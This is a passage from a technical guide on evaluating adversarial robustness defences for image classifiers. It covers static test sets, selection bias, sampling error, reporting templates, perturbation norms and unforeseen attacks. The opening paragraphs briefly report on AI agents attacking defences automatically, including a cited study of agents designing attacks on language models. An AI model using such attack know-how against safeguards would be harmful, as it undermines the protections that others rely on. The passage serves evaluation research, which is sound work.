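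Many of the AI agents' failures to break defences had nothing to do with how robust the defences were. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. A developer who reports that an AI agent failed to break a defence should therefore show that the agent got past such problems.

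These results are more than a year old and probably underestimate current agents. The public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. *Claudini* (2026), which studies attacks on language models, reports that AI agents designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but that the agents did much worse without access to the code of earlier attacks.

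Image defences are unusually easy to check automatically, since a program can measure how much a picture was changed and check whether the new label is correct. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the shift to language models has made problems in this field harder to define, solve and evaluate. They add that even robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

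## How can accuracy on adversarial examples mislead, and what makes a report fair?

Even a strong, correctly coded attack can produce a misleading percentage if the developer runs it on one model and scores another. Suppose a developer adds a filter to an ordinary classifier and has 1,000 test images. Without the filter, the classifier labels 950 of them correctly, and an attack fools it on 940 of those. The developer passes the 940 adversarial images through the filter, and the classifier now labels 800 of them correctly, so the developer reports 85% "accuracy on adversarial examples". An evaluator then attacks the classifier and filter together, and the classifier labels only 50 of the 1,000 images correctly.

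| Test | Images counted | Labelled correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved adversarial images, no filter | 940 | 0 | 0% |
| Saved adversarial images, with filter | 940 | 800 | 85% |
| Attack on the bare classifier | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Attack on the classifier and filter together | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The fair comparison is between the filter's robust accuracy of 5% and the undefended classifier's 1%. The 85% figure is misleading for two reasons. First, the developer used a static adversarial set, a stored collection of adversarial images made once against one model and reused to test others. Second, the developer selected the images based on the undefended classifier's failures, which left out 60 of the 1,000.

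Correcting one fault at a time shows how much each affects the score. The 60 missing images are the 50 that the bare classifier got wrong before any attack and the 10 on which the attack failed. If the filtered classifier labels 5 of the 50 and 9 of the 10 correctly, its score on all 1,000 is 81.4%. Selecting images therefore added less than four points here, and using a static set added the other 76.

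### Images made against a different model

Almost any change to a model can look like a defence when the model is tested on a static set of adversarial images. Wang, Ge and their co-authors made images on a ResNet-50 and used them to attack a ViT that had no defence. The ViT would still score 92.5% on the images made with ten plain gradient-sign steps.

Carlini and colleagues call tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against such an attacker, but only to show that some failed even then. They now regret not making this purpose explicit and discourage others from citing their work to justify such tests.

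The score also depends on which model the attacker used to make the images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares an attacker who can choose a defended or undefended substitute model with an attacker limited to undefended ones. Having that choice increased the expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the loss was 3.73 times as large, which implies a rise from about 4.6 to 17.2 points.

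*Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise reports that adversarial images made on adversarially trained models transfer significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. However, Djilani and co-authors found that using robust models as substitutes made one transfer attack much weaker against an ordinary network. A fixed set of adversarial images that is hard for one model may therefore be easy for another.

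A static set can even consist mostly of unmodified images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found this when they re-examined the neural-ODE defence in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The defence's developers built one version on a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and tested it partly on images that AutoAttack had produced against the TRADES network. Most of these images were unmodified because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image if the network already mislabels it or if the attack fails.

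The TRADES network had a robust accuracy of 53.9%, so AutoAttack returned at least that share of the images unchanged. If the network's clean accuracy was about 85%, as RobustBench lists for a TRADES model, AutoAttack altered only about 31% of them. The neural-ODE version scored 60.9% on this set. Croce, Gowal and colleagues then ran APGD on the TRADES network for every image, using several losses, and tested the neural-ODE version on the results. Its accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the TRADES network it was meant to improve.

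Testing on a static set can still be an easy way to reject a defence, since a filter that fails on old images needs no further testing. But a good result soon goes out of date. Athalye and colleagues require an adaptive attack to come after the defence is final, so a developer who changes the filter has to design the attack again. They liken the final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

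### Images chosen by one model's mistakes

The choice of test images can make accuracy misleading even without an attack. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 50 of 1,000 clean images, and 20 of these errors are on the same images. On the 50 images that classifier A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On the 50 that B gets wrong, the scores are reversed. Both classifiers have 95% accuracy on the full set, so which one looks better depends only on which images are chosen. The undefended model's 0% in the filter example arises in the same way.

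Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with language models. For each of 18 models, they built simple classifiers on the model's features and kept only the questions from four text datasets that those classifiers tended to get wrong. On one dataset with three possible answers per question, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. No model scored above 45% on the questions selected using the strongest model.

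The selection lowered the scores of the selecting model, and of others fine-tuned from the same base, especially sharply. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of selecting model, partly because their scores had become so close. Human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining questions. These experiments selected unmodified text rather than perturbed images, so the size of the effect may differ for images, but the bias towards the selecting model's weaknesses doesn't depend on the kind of data.

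Selecting images that the *defended* model labels correctly is less harmful, provided the developer says so. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers that compress images, started one attack on a diffusion purifier with 64 correctly classified images, which is a very small sample however the images are selected. It states that its figures apply to a subset with 100% clean accuracy, so a reader who also knows the clean accuracy on all images can convert them to robust accuracy. The 85% in the filter example can't be converted this way, because the developer selected images that the undefended model labelled correctly.

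### How far chance can move a score

A test uses a sample of the images that a classifier might face, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If the images are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n images is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In about 95 of 100 such samples, the measured score falls within this distance of the accuracy on the whole population of similar images. At 70% accuracy, the margins are:

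| Images | 95% margin, in points | Where evaluators used this number |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.2 | the attack in *Keep It Real* |
| 512 | 4.0 | tests of DiffPure, *ADBM* and *NADD* |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | AutoAttack's first tests on ImageNet |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | the full CIFAR-10 test set |

Developers of purifiers use small samples because each attack takes so much computation. In *Keep It Real*, one successful attack on diffusion purifiers took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

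Nie and colleagues checked their sample of 512 images by attacking older models on it and comparing the scores with RobustBench's. Most scores differed by less than 1.5 points, though one ImageNet model scored 31.06% on the sample and 29.22% on RobustBench. This is good evidence that the sample was not unusually hard or easy for those models. A new purifier may fail on different images, so its score still has a margin of error of about four points.

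*NADD* reports robust accuracy on 512 images and clean accuracy on the whole test set, citing earlier checks of this kind as justification. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't reliably estimate how many correct labels survive the attack, because the figures describe different sets of images. *ADBM* ran its attack three times on a sample of 512 images. Repetition reduces the effect of random choices in the attack and purifier, but not the effect of which images were sampled.

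Small samples also affect tests of the evaluation tools. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated robustness test, reports that one of the test's checks detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 known cases, or 92%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%. The usual exact formula puts the lower end nearer 62%, but either interval is much more informative than the 92% alone.

A margin of error accounts only for which images were sampled, and a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by far more than that margin. The filter's 85% accuracy on 940 images has a margin of about 2.3 points, but its robust accuracy is 5%.

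### Comparing two models on the same images

When two models are tested on the same 512 images, the evaluator can look at the images on which their results differ. Suppose model A still classifies 358 images correctly under attack (69.9%) and model B 374 (73.0%). The table shows two ways to get these totals.

| | Only A correct | Only B correct | Difference | 95% margin of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
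| The models mostly fail on the same images | 4 | 20 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| The models often fail on different images | 50 | 66 | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |

In the first case, B is very probably more robust to this attack. In the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the models had been tested on two separate random samples of 512 images, the margin of error would be 5.5 points.

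This is a paired comparison, so an evaluator needs each model's result on every image, not just the two percentages. The attack has to run separately against each model, so the adversarial images will differ, but they must start from the same originals.

### A smaller version of a standard test

A developer with little computing power may shorten AutoAttack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, did so to test a new final layer that labels an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. He used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 and left out the FAB attack. He estimates that this raised scores by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench. His results for four CIFAR-10 models, in per cent, can be set beside the leaderboard's:

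| RobustBench rank | Network | RobustBench | Shortened test | Shortened test, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 43 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.61 | 58.0 | 63.6 |

The unmodified models scored between 0 and 0.6 points higher than they do on RobustBench. The attack was shorter and therefore weaker, but the 2,500 images may also have been slightly easier or harder than the full set, and the margin of error at 70% accuracy is 1.8 points. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

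A fair report compares the 76.4% with 74.1%, the same network's score in the same test. That is a gain of 2.3 points, accompanied by a fall in clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The 76.4% isn't comparable with RobustBench scores, though such a comparison would put it 2.7 points above the leader.

Wang argues that the shortened test doesn't affect comparisons because every model had the same settings. That is reasonable for the four original networks, but less so for the modified ones. He says the new layer causes misleading gradients and sudden jumps in the output, so he added Square Attack and attacks on smoother substitutes. Using fewer steps may weaken an attack more on such a model than on an ordinary one. The new layer also computes its typical examples partly from the other images in the same batch, so a full report would state the batch size and whether an attacker may alter those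 images.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Readers also need to know how accurate a robust classifier would have been without its defence. Bunzel estimated this in VanillaBench, published in July 2026, for the 186 robust models on the four main RobustBench leaderboards. For each model, he looked up the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or the nearest one available. The gaps are in percentage points:

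| Images and norm | All matched models | Mean gap | Exact matches | Mean gap, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 96 | 7.59 | 41 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 3.50 | 9 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 38 | 17.47 | 10 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 30 | 8.52 | 30 | 8.52 |

The average gap thus ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points, or from 4.0 to 14.0 if only exact matches are counted. These numbers come from the paper's tables. Some of its figure captions contradict them, including one with the false claim that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy.

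For 94 of the 184 matches, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one as a proxy. For WideResNet-70-16, he used WideResNet-40-8. The first number is the network's depth and the second its width. The number of weights grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so the proxy has about a seventh as many. An ordinary network of the full size might well be more accurate than the proxy, in which case the comparison understates how much accuracy the robust model lost. One robust L2 model scored 0.17 points above its proxy, but this doesn't rule out that making it robust reduced its accuracy.

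Bunzel writes that exact matching narrows the gap, but his tables show this only for CIFAR-100, where the proxies appear to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a stated gap of 20.21 points, which implies 95.34% accuracy for the ordinary model used for comparison. He gives that same figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with ten classes. His usual CIFAR-100 reference, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75%. If he used the CIFAR-10 figure by mistake, the 17.5-point gap is too large and the 14.0-point gap is a better estimate, although it rests on only ten models.

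Comparing networks with the same architecture leaves some uncertainty too, because accuracy also depends on training. Bunzel's source gives 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. Choosing one baseline over the other changes a defence's apparent loss of accuracy on unaltered images by 1.2 points. A developer can avoid this by training the same network on the same data with and without the defence.

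### Larger networks and more training data

A new training method may score well because it is good or because its developers used a larger network and more data. Some entries on RobustBench come from the same paper and differ mainly in these resources:

| Paper | Network | Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | WideResNet-34-10 | none listed | 57.09% |
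| same | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.73% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 58.50% |
| same | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million | 63.38% |
| same | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 66.10% |

In the first pair, the version with synthetic images scored 10.6 points higher despite using a shallower network. In the second paper, changing the network alone raised accuracy by 7.6 points. Differences this large can hide a method's own effect, which is often only a point or two.

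The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real image in the 50,000-image training set. RobustBench's "Extra data" column doesn't count them. A complete report would also identify the data used to train the image generator, since a generator trained on outside photographs could pass some of their information on to the classifier.

Training compute differs just as widely. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the Bartoldson study behind the leading model, used 238 training runs and more than 10^22 arithmetic operations. At 10^14 operations per second, that would take over three years. The study also matched the previous best robustness with 20% less training compute by choosing a network size better suited to the budget. Its scores therefore reflect both how much compute it used and how efficiently it used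 it, and reporting the number of operations helps readers separate the two.

### Ensembles and slow defences

An ensemble combines several networks, so it uses more computation on each image. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) mixes the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier and a robust one. This works because the robust classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A third network adjusts the mixture for each image. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any model then listed.

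On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the same method at 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy, using a robust WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million synthetic images. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images has 93.25% and 70.69%. The ensemble is about two points more accurate on clean images and 2.6 points less accurate under attack, and it also has to run a ResNet-152 and the mixing network. Users may find this worthwhile, but to decide they need to know both accuracies and the extra computation required.

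Some defences cost hundreds of times as much as the classifier they protect. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-evaluated nine that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure for each image. The table gives five of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Time relative to the bare network | Reported | Re-evaluated | Bare network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE block | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
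| Purifier that adds noise | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Purifier with a generative model | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Purifier that uses extra images | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Purifier with a helper network | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. In the second row, the network scored 61.0% with the purifier but 63.0% without it. In the third row, the purifier added robustness, but it still scored about ten points less than Mądry's adversarially trained network, which needs only one ordinary run per image. Running times are rougher than the accuracies because they also depend on hardware and code.

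The settings of a slow defence can matter as much as its design. *ADBM* tested DiffPure with two procedures for removing noise, each with 100 steps. One gave 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy, and the other gave 93.50% and 41.21%. If a report names its baseline only as "DiffPure", readers can't tell which version a new purifier beat.

### Budgets that only look equal

Two scores "at 8/255" may involve different budgets if the developers measured pixels on different scales. A change of 8/255 equals eight brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 1, but only four on a scale from −1 to 1. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR images. A change of 8/255 made after this rescaling equals only about two brightness steps. A developer who applies the attack's limit after the rescaling instead of before it can therefore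 test about a quarter of the intended budget without noticing.

Smaller mismatches come from rounding. Seven of the CIFAR-10 L∞ entries on RobustBench carry a note that they use 0.031, or about 7.9 brightness steps, instead of 8/255. The TRADES model loses about 32 points between a budget of zero and the standard eight steps, or four points per step on average, so a tenth of a step should change its score by only about 0.4 points. But if the attacker has to save the images in 8-bit form, a budget of 7.9 steps allows changes of only seven whole steps, and the difference in score becomes larger.

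Developers sometimes openly choose an easier perturbation budget. Croce, Gowal and their co-authors tested nine defences, one of which corrects a network's internal values while it runs. Its developers reported 11% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 34.5% at 2/255. In the re-evaluation at 2/255, its accuracy was 5.6%.

### A short reporting template

Most of these problems are easy to spot if the developer reports a few facts alongside the score. The template below draws on the problems above and the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. Its example entries describe the hypothetical filter, with invented values for details not given earlier.

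Comparisons with earlier defences should use their lowest known scores, so a table should not list MeanSparse at its uncorrected score. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced this to 80%, Carlini and his co-authors say that new papers should report 80%. They also ask developers to release the exact model they tested, with a script that classifies an image in one command. Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them.

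| What to report | Example entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | any wrong label; L∞ limit of 8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale; attacker knows the filter | Nobody can test or compare a claim without its limits. |
| Test images | 1,000, chosen at random before any attack | The number determines the sampling error, and the method of choice can favour a model. |
| Clean accuracy | 95% without the filter, 93% with it | A defence may cost more in everyday errors than it is worth. |
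| Robust accuracy over all images | 5.0%, with a margin of 1.4 points | A fixed denominator prevents selection by one model's failures. |
| Same network without the defence | 1.0% under its own attack | The difference shows what the defence adds. |
| Attack and settings | PGD with BPDA, 200 steps of 1/255, 5 restarts, designed for the final filter; strength checks attached | Other people can repeat the attack and look for weaknesses in it. |
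| Random choices | none; otherwise, the number of runs and the counting rule | One defence can have very different scores under different rules. |
| Earlier defences | lowest known scores, at the same budget and preferably on the same images | An outdated or easier baseline makes a new defence look better. |
| Resources | network size, real and synthetic training images, training compute, time per image | Readers can separate the method's effect from that of extra resources. |
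| Files | code, weights and the result for each image | Other people can attack the actual model and make paired comparisons. |

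## What does a high score against small pixel changes leave untested?

A developer can fill in every row of that template correctly and still mark some right answers as wrong. Robust accuracy counts an attacked image as an error whenever the classifier's label differs from the image's original label. This assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, even the standard budget of 8/255 seems large enough to alter what some images show.

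### A predicted ceiling near 90%

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the study behind RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model, examined whether more computing power could bring robust accuracy close to 100%. Bartoldson and his co-authors trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They used image generators of varying quality and measured that quality by FID, a statistic that compares generated images with real ones and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it:

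L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E, so the loss can't fall below E. In one version of the fit, E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero.

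The lower of these limits corresponds to an accuracy ceiling near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would require roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. Running that many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors available at the time.

The scaling law was useful for predictions at a smaller scale. According to the law, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computing power its developers had used. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computing power on more images, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the old record. The 90% ceiling is much less certain, because it is an extrapolation to about a billion times the computing power used for the leading model.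 It also describes one family of networks and one training method, and the researchers call for better algorithms and architectures.

### Can people still recognise the attacked images?

To find out why a ceiling might exist, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that can describe pictures, labelled only the attacked versions.

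The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If both had labelled the other 7,371 test images perfectly, the people would have averaged 90.46% on the whole test set and GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, some of which no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the model, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

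The human figure's close agreement with the predicted ceiling is weaker support than it seems. The people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, which are only 32 pixels wide, so roughly a third of their ten-point shortfall is unrelated to the attack. The model had mislabelled 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and AutoAttack normally returns such images unchanged. Unless the team altered that setting, about a quarter of the "attacked" images were unmodified.

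There were also only three labellers, all of whom worked on the study. Nobody designed the images to fool people or GPT-4, so the results don't show how either would do against an attack aimed at them. The 44% is therefore a transfer result for one model that handles both images and text, not a measure of its robustness.

The study gives good evidence that pixel changes within the standard budget sometimes alter what people see, but only a rough estimate of how often. The rate may differ for another model, since an attack produces different images for each model.

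### When the classifier should have changed its answer

The human study covered only images that the model got wrong, so it missed any opposite errors among the images scored as correct. For example, an attacker could change a picture of a horse until people call it a deer, and the test would still count the classifier's answer of "horse" as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images altered so that the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples. In one of them, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a robust classifier still labels it a 3.

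They argue that no choice of budget can solve this problem, because norms don't match human perception. In one ImageNet picture, a change with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. A classifier that ignores every change of that size gets the pineapple wrong, and one that responds to every such change gets the noisy goldfinch wrong. A distance that always placed pictures of the same object closer together than pictures of different objects would avoid this, but building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it could be used to label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

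Tramèr and colleagues generated invariance-based examples automatically. For each MNIST digit, they searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The last two columns show how often each of two classifiers also gave the successful examples their new label.

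| Limit on the change | Attacks that changed people's label | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network adversarially trained at 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | 80% | 56% |

Only the first row uses the budget that the second network was trained for, and it is based on about 21 images. But the difference between the networks is in the same direction in every row, and networks trained for larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even the ordinary network failed to predict most of the new labels at 0.3, so adversarial training worsened an existing weakness.

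A classifier can be proven robust to small pixel changes and still make this error. One MNIST classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically generated examples within that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63%. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, and the classifier matched people's labels on 12% of those. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier keeps its answer, even when a 3 has become a 5 and the answer should change.

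MNIST makes the problem unusually severe, because a budget of 0.4 is close to the 0.5 at which an attacker can turn every digit the same grey. Budgets for colour photographs are far smaller, but Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images, about three times the standard budget, reliably misled people. Training on images that were rotated and shifted as well as attacked helped on MNIST, but networks trained this way for large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

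### Robust under one norm, weak under another

Most images attacked within the standard limits on pixel change still belong to their original class. But a high score on them may be weak evidence of how well a defence handles a different kind of change, even one that is just as hard to see.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against L∞ attacks alone, then attacked it under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, did the same with several ImageNet networks. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The budgets for L∞, L2 and L1 are 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 2 and 75 on ImageNet.

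| Network | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 |
| The same, after brief training for L∞ and L1 | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet, trained for L∞ | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| The same design with a different first stage | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |

The first network kept much of its accuracy under L2 attacks but almost none under L1 attacks. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn four pixels from black to white, which is very different from the faint pattern over the whole picture that the network was trained on.

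The two ImageNet networks would be nearly tied on an L∞ leaderboard. They differ only in how they first process the image. One cuts it into separate 4 × 4 patches, and the other scans it with small overlapping filters. Yet the second is about 11 points more accurate against L2 attacks and 10 points more accurate against L1 attacks.

A network's L∞ score can rise while its L2 and L1 scores fall. Singh and colleagues started another version of the patch-based network from an ordinary pre-trained one, then altered the training images more heavily, for example by blending pairs of them. The heavier alterations raised its L∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%, while its L2 accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.1% and its L1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%.

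Developers can repair much of this weakness if they know which norms matter. Croce and Hein produced the result in the table's second row with only three more passes through the training data, which lowered L∞ accuracy by about four points. They attacked the network under L1 and L∞ during those passes but never under L2, and its L2 accuracy still rose by eight points.

Their explanation starts with a linear classifier. If no permitted L1 or L∞ change can alter the label, no weighted average of two such changes can either. For these CIFAR-10 budgets, the averages include every change with an L2 length of up to 0.61, which covers the standard L2 budget of 0.5. Without the averages, the guarantee would extend only to an L2 length of 0.22. The argument is a rule of thumb for neural networks because they aren't linear.

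If an attacker can choose the norm, the relevant score is union accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly under all three attacks. It was 7.7% for the first CIFAR-10 network and 42.2% after the extra training. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed the lowest score under any single norm. The first network's average over the three norms was 38.5%, which hides its weakness against an attacker who can choose among them.

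The gap persists in newer comparisons. *Auto-ART* reports a 23.5-point difference between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. It also describes MultiRobustBench, a test of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. That result depends heavily on the maximum attack strength, because a large enough change to the image defeats any classifier.

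### Attacks the developer has not seen

Developers who train for three norms still assume they know what the attacker will do. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption with a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, of eight attacks that developers are not allowed to use in training. One overlays a pattern like wood grain, another adds snowflakes, and others warp the picture or shift its colours in horizontal bands.

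Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of an effect, such as the brightness of individual flakes in the snow attack, rather than the pixels themselves. The attacker has full access to the model, and the limit applies to the settings. A human study checked that people could still recognise the pictures at the strength used for the main score, which is the average accuracy over the eight attacks.

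The table gives results in per cent from the October 2023 version of the paper. The L∞ column is for a PGD attack at 4/255.

| Model | Clean | L∞ | Average of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained for L∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained for L2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
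| ConvNeXt-base, trained for L∞ at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training for L∞ raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy under unforeseen attacks, but only to 10%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network whose accuracy fell to zero under the L∞ attack, did almost twice as well. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, had the highest average, 27.7%. (Its L∞ score is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives that as 27.7% too.) Someone choosing among these models by L∞ score would therefore pass over the one that best resists unforeseen attacks.

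Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger starting point than L∞ training, but the ResNet-50 results support this only narrowly. The L2 version's whole advantage comes from one attack, on the picture's JPEG encoding, where it scored 39.7% and the L∞ version scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 version averaged 10.2% and the L∞ version 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training scored about four points higher with the original training images, but the two methods were level when the developers added 50 million synthetic images.

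Combining methods was more promising. A CIFAR-10 network trained with PixMix, which mixes training pictures with other images such as fractals, scored 15.0% on the unforeseen attacks. The score was 37.3% with L∞ training at 4/255 and 45.1% with both.

The average score suits a developer who expects a mix of attackers, each using one fixed method. It overstates robustness if one attacker can try all eight methods. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base scored 47.9% against wood grain but 2.5% against coloured polygons, so such an attacker would reduce its score to 2.5% or lower.

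### Bad weather is not an adversary

Tests of common corruptions also use snow, fog and JPEG compression, and their scores look similar to those of ImageNet-UA. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. Unlike ImageNet-UA, it has no attacker searching for the worst case.

Suppose, for each picture, one snow pattern in 100 makes a classifier mislabel it. With random snow, the classifier would be right 99% of the time. An attacker who can search the patterns would find one that works for every picture, and accuracy would be zero.

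Kaufmann and colleagues saw this difference in their own attacks. Before optimisation, the effects lowered accuracy moderately, and models that did better on ImageNet-C also tended to do better against them. After optimisation, the models' scores more closely resembled the pattern seen with norm-bounded attacks.

### Do real attackers make small pixel changes?

The norm-bounded attacker must start from a given picture and change it very slightly, but many real attackers face neither restriction. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down instead of computing a faint pattern. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Gilmer and others on the rules of adversarial example research, argue that the usual threat model may miss many real concerns.

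"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries", which introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark, gives online advertising as an example. Advertisers alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts. The adverts must stay readable and attractive, but it doesn't matter if some pixels change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The ad blockers' developers also can't train on the next trick in advance, which is the situation ImageNet-UA is meant to imitate.

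Physical objects can also change a picture by more than the norm-bounded model allows. The stickers that Raju and Lipasti simulated on stop signs are conspicuous, and they changed the pictures by about a fifth of their L2 norm, typically far more than a certificate for small L2 changes covers.

They also tried randomised smoothing, which provides such certificates, against the stickers. For the easiest target label, the attack succeeded on 67.5%, 70% and 22.5% of the pictures at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 90% for the undefended network. It succeeded about as often against networks trained on noisy pictures but used without the vote (62.5%, 80% and 25%), so the smoothing itself added little. With only 40 pictures, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but two of the three smoothed classifiers clearly gave poor protection.

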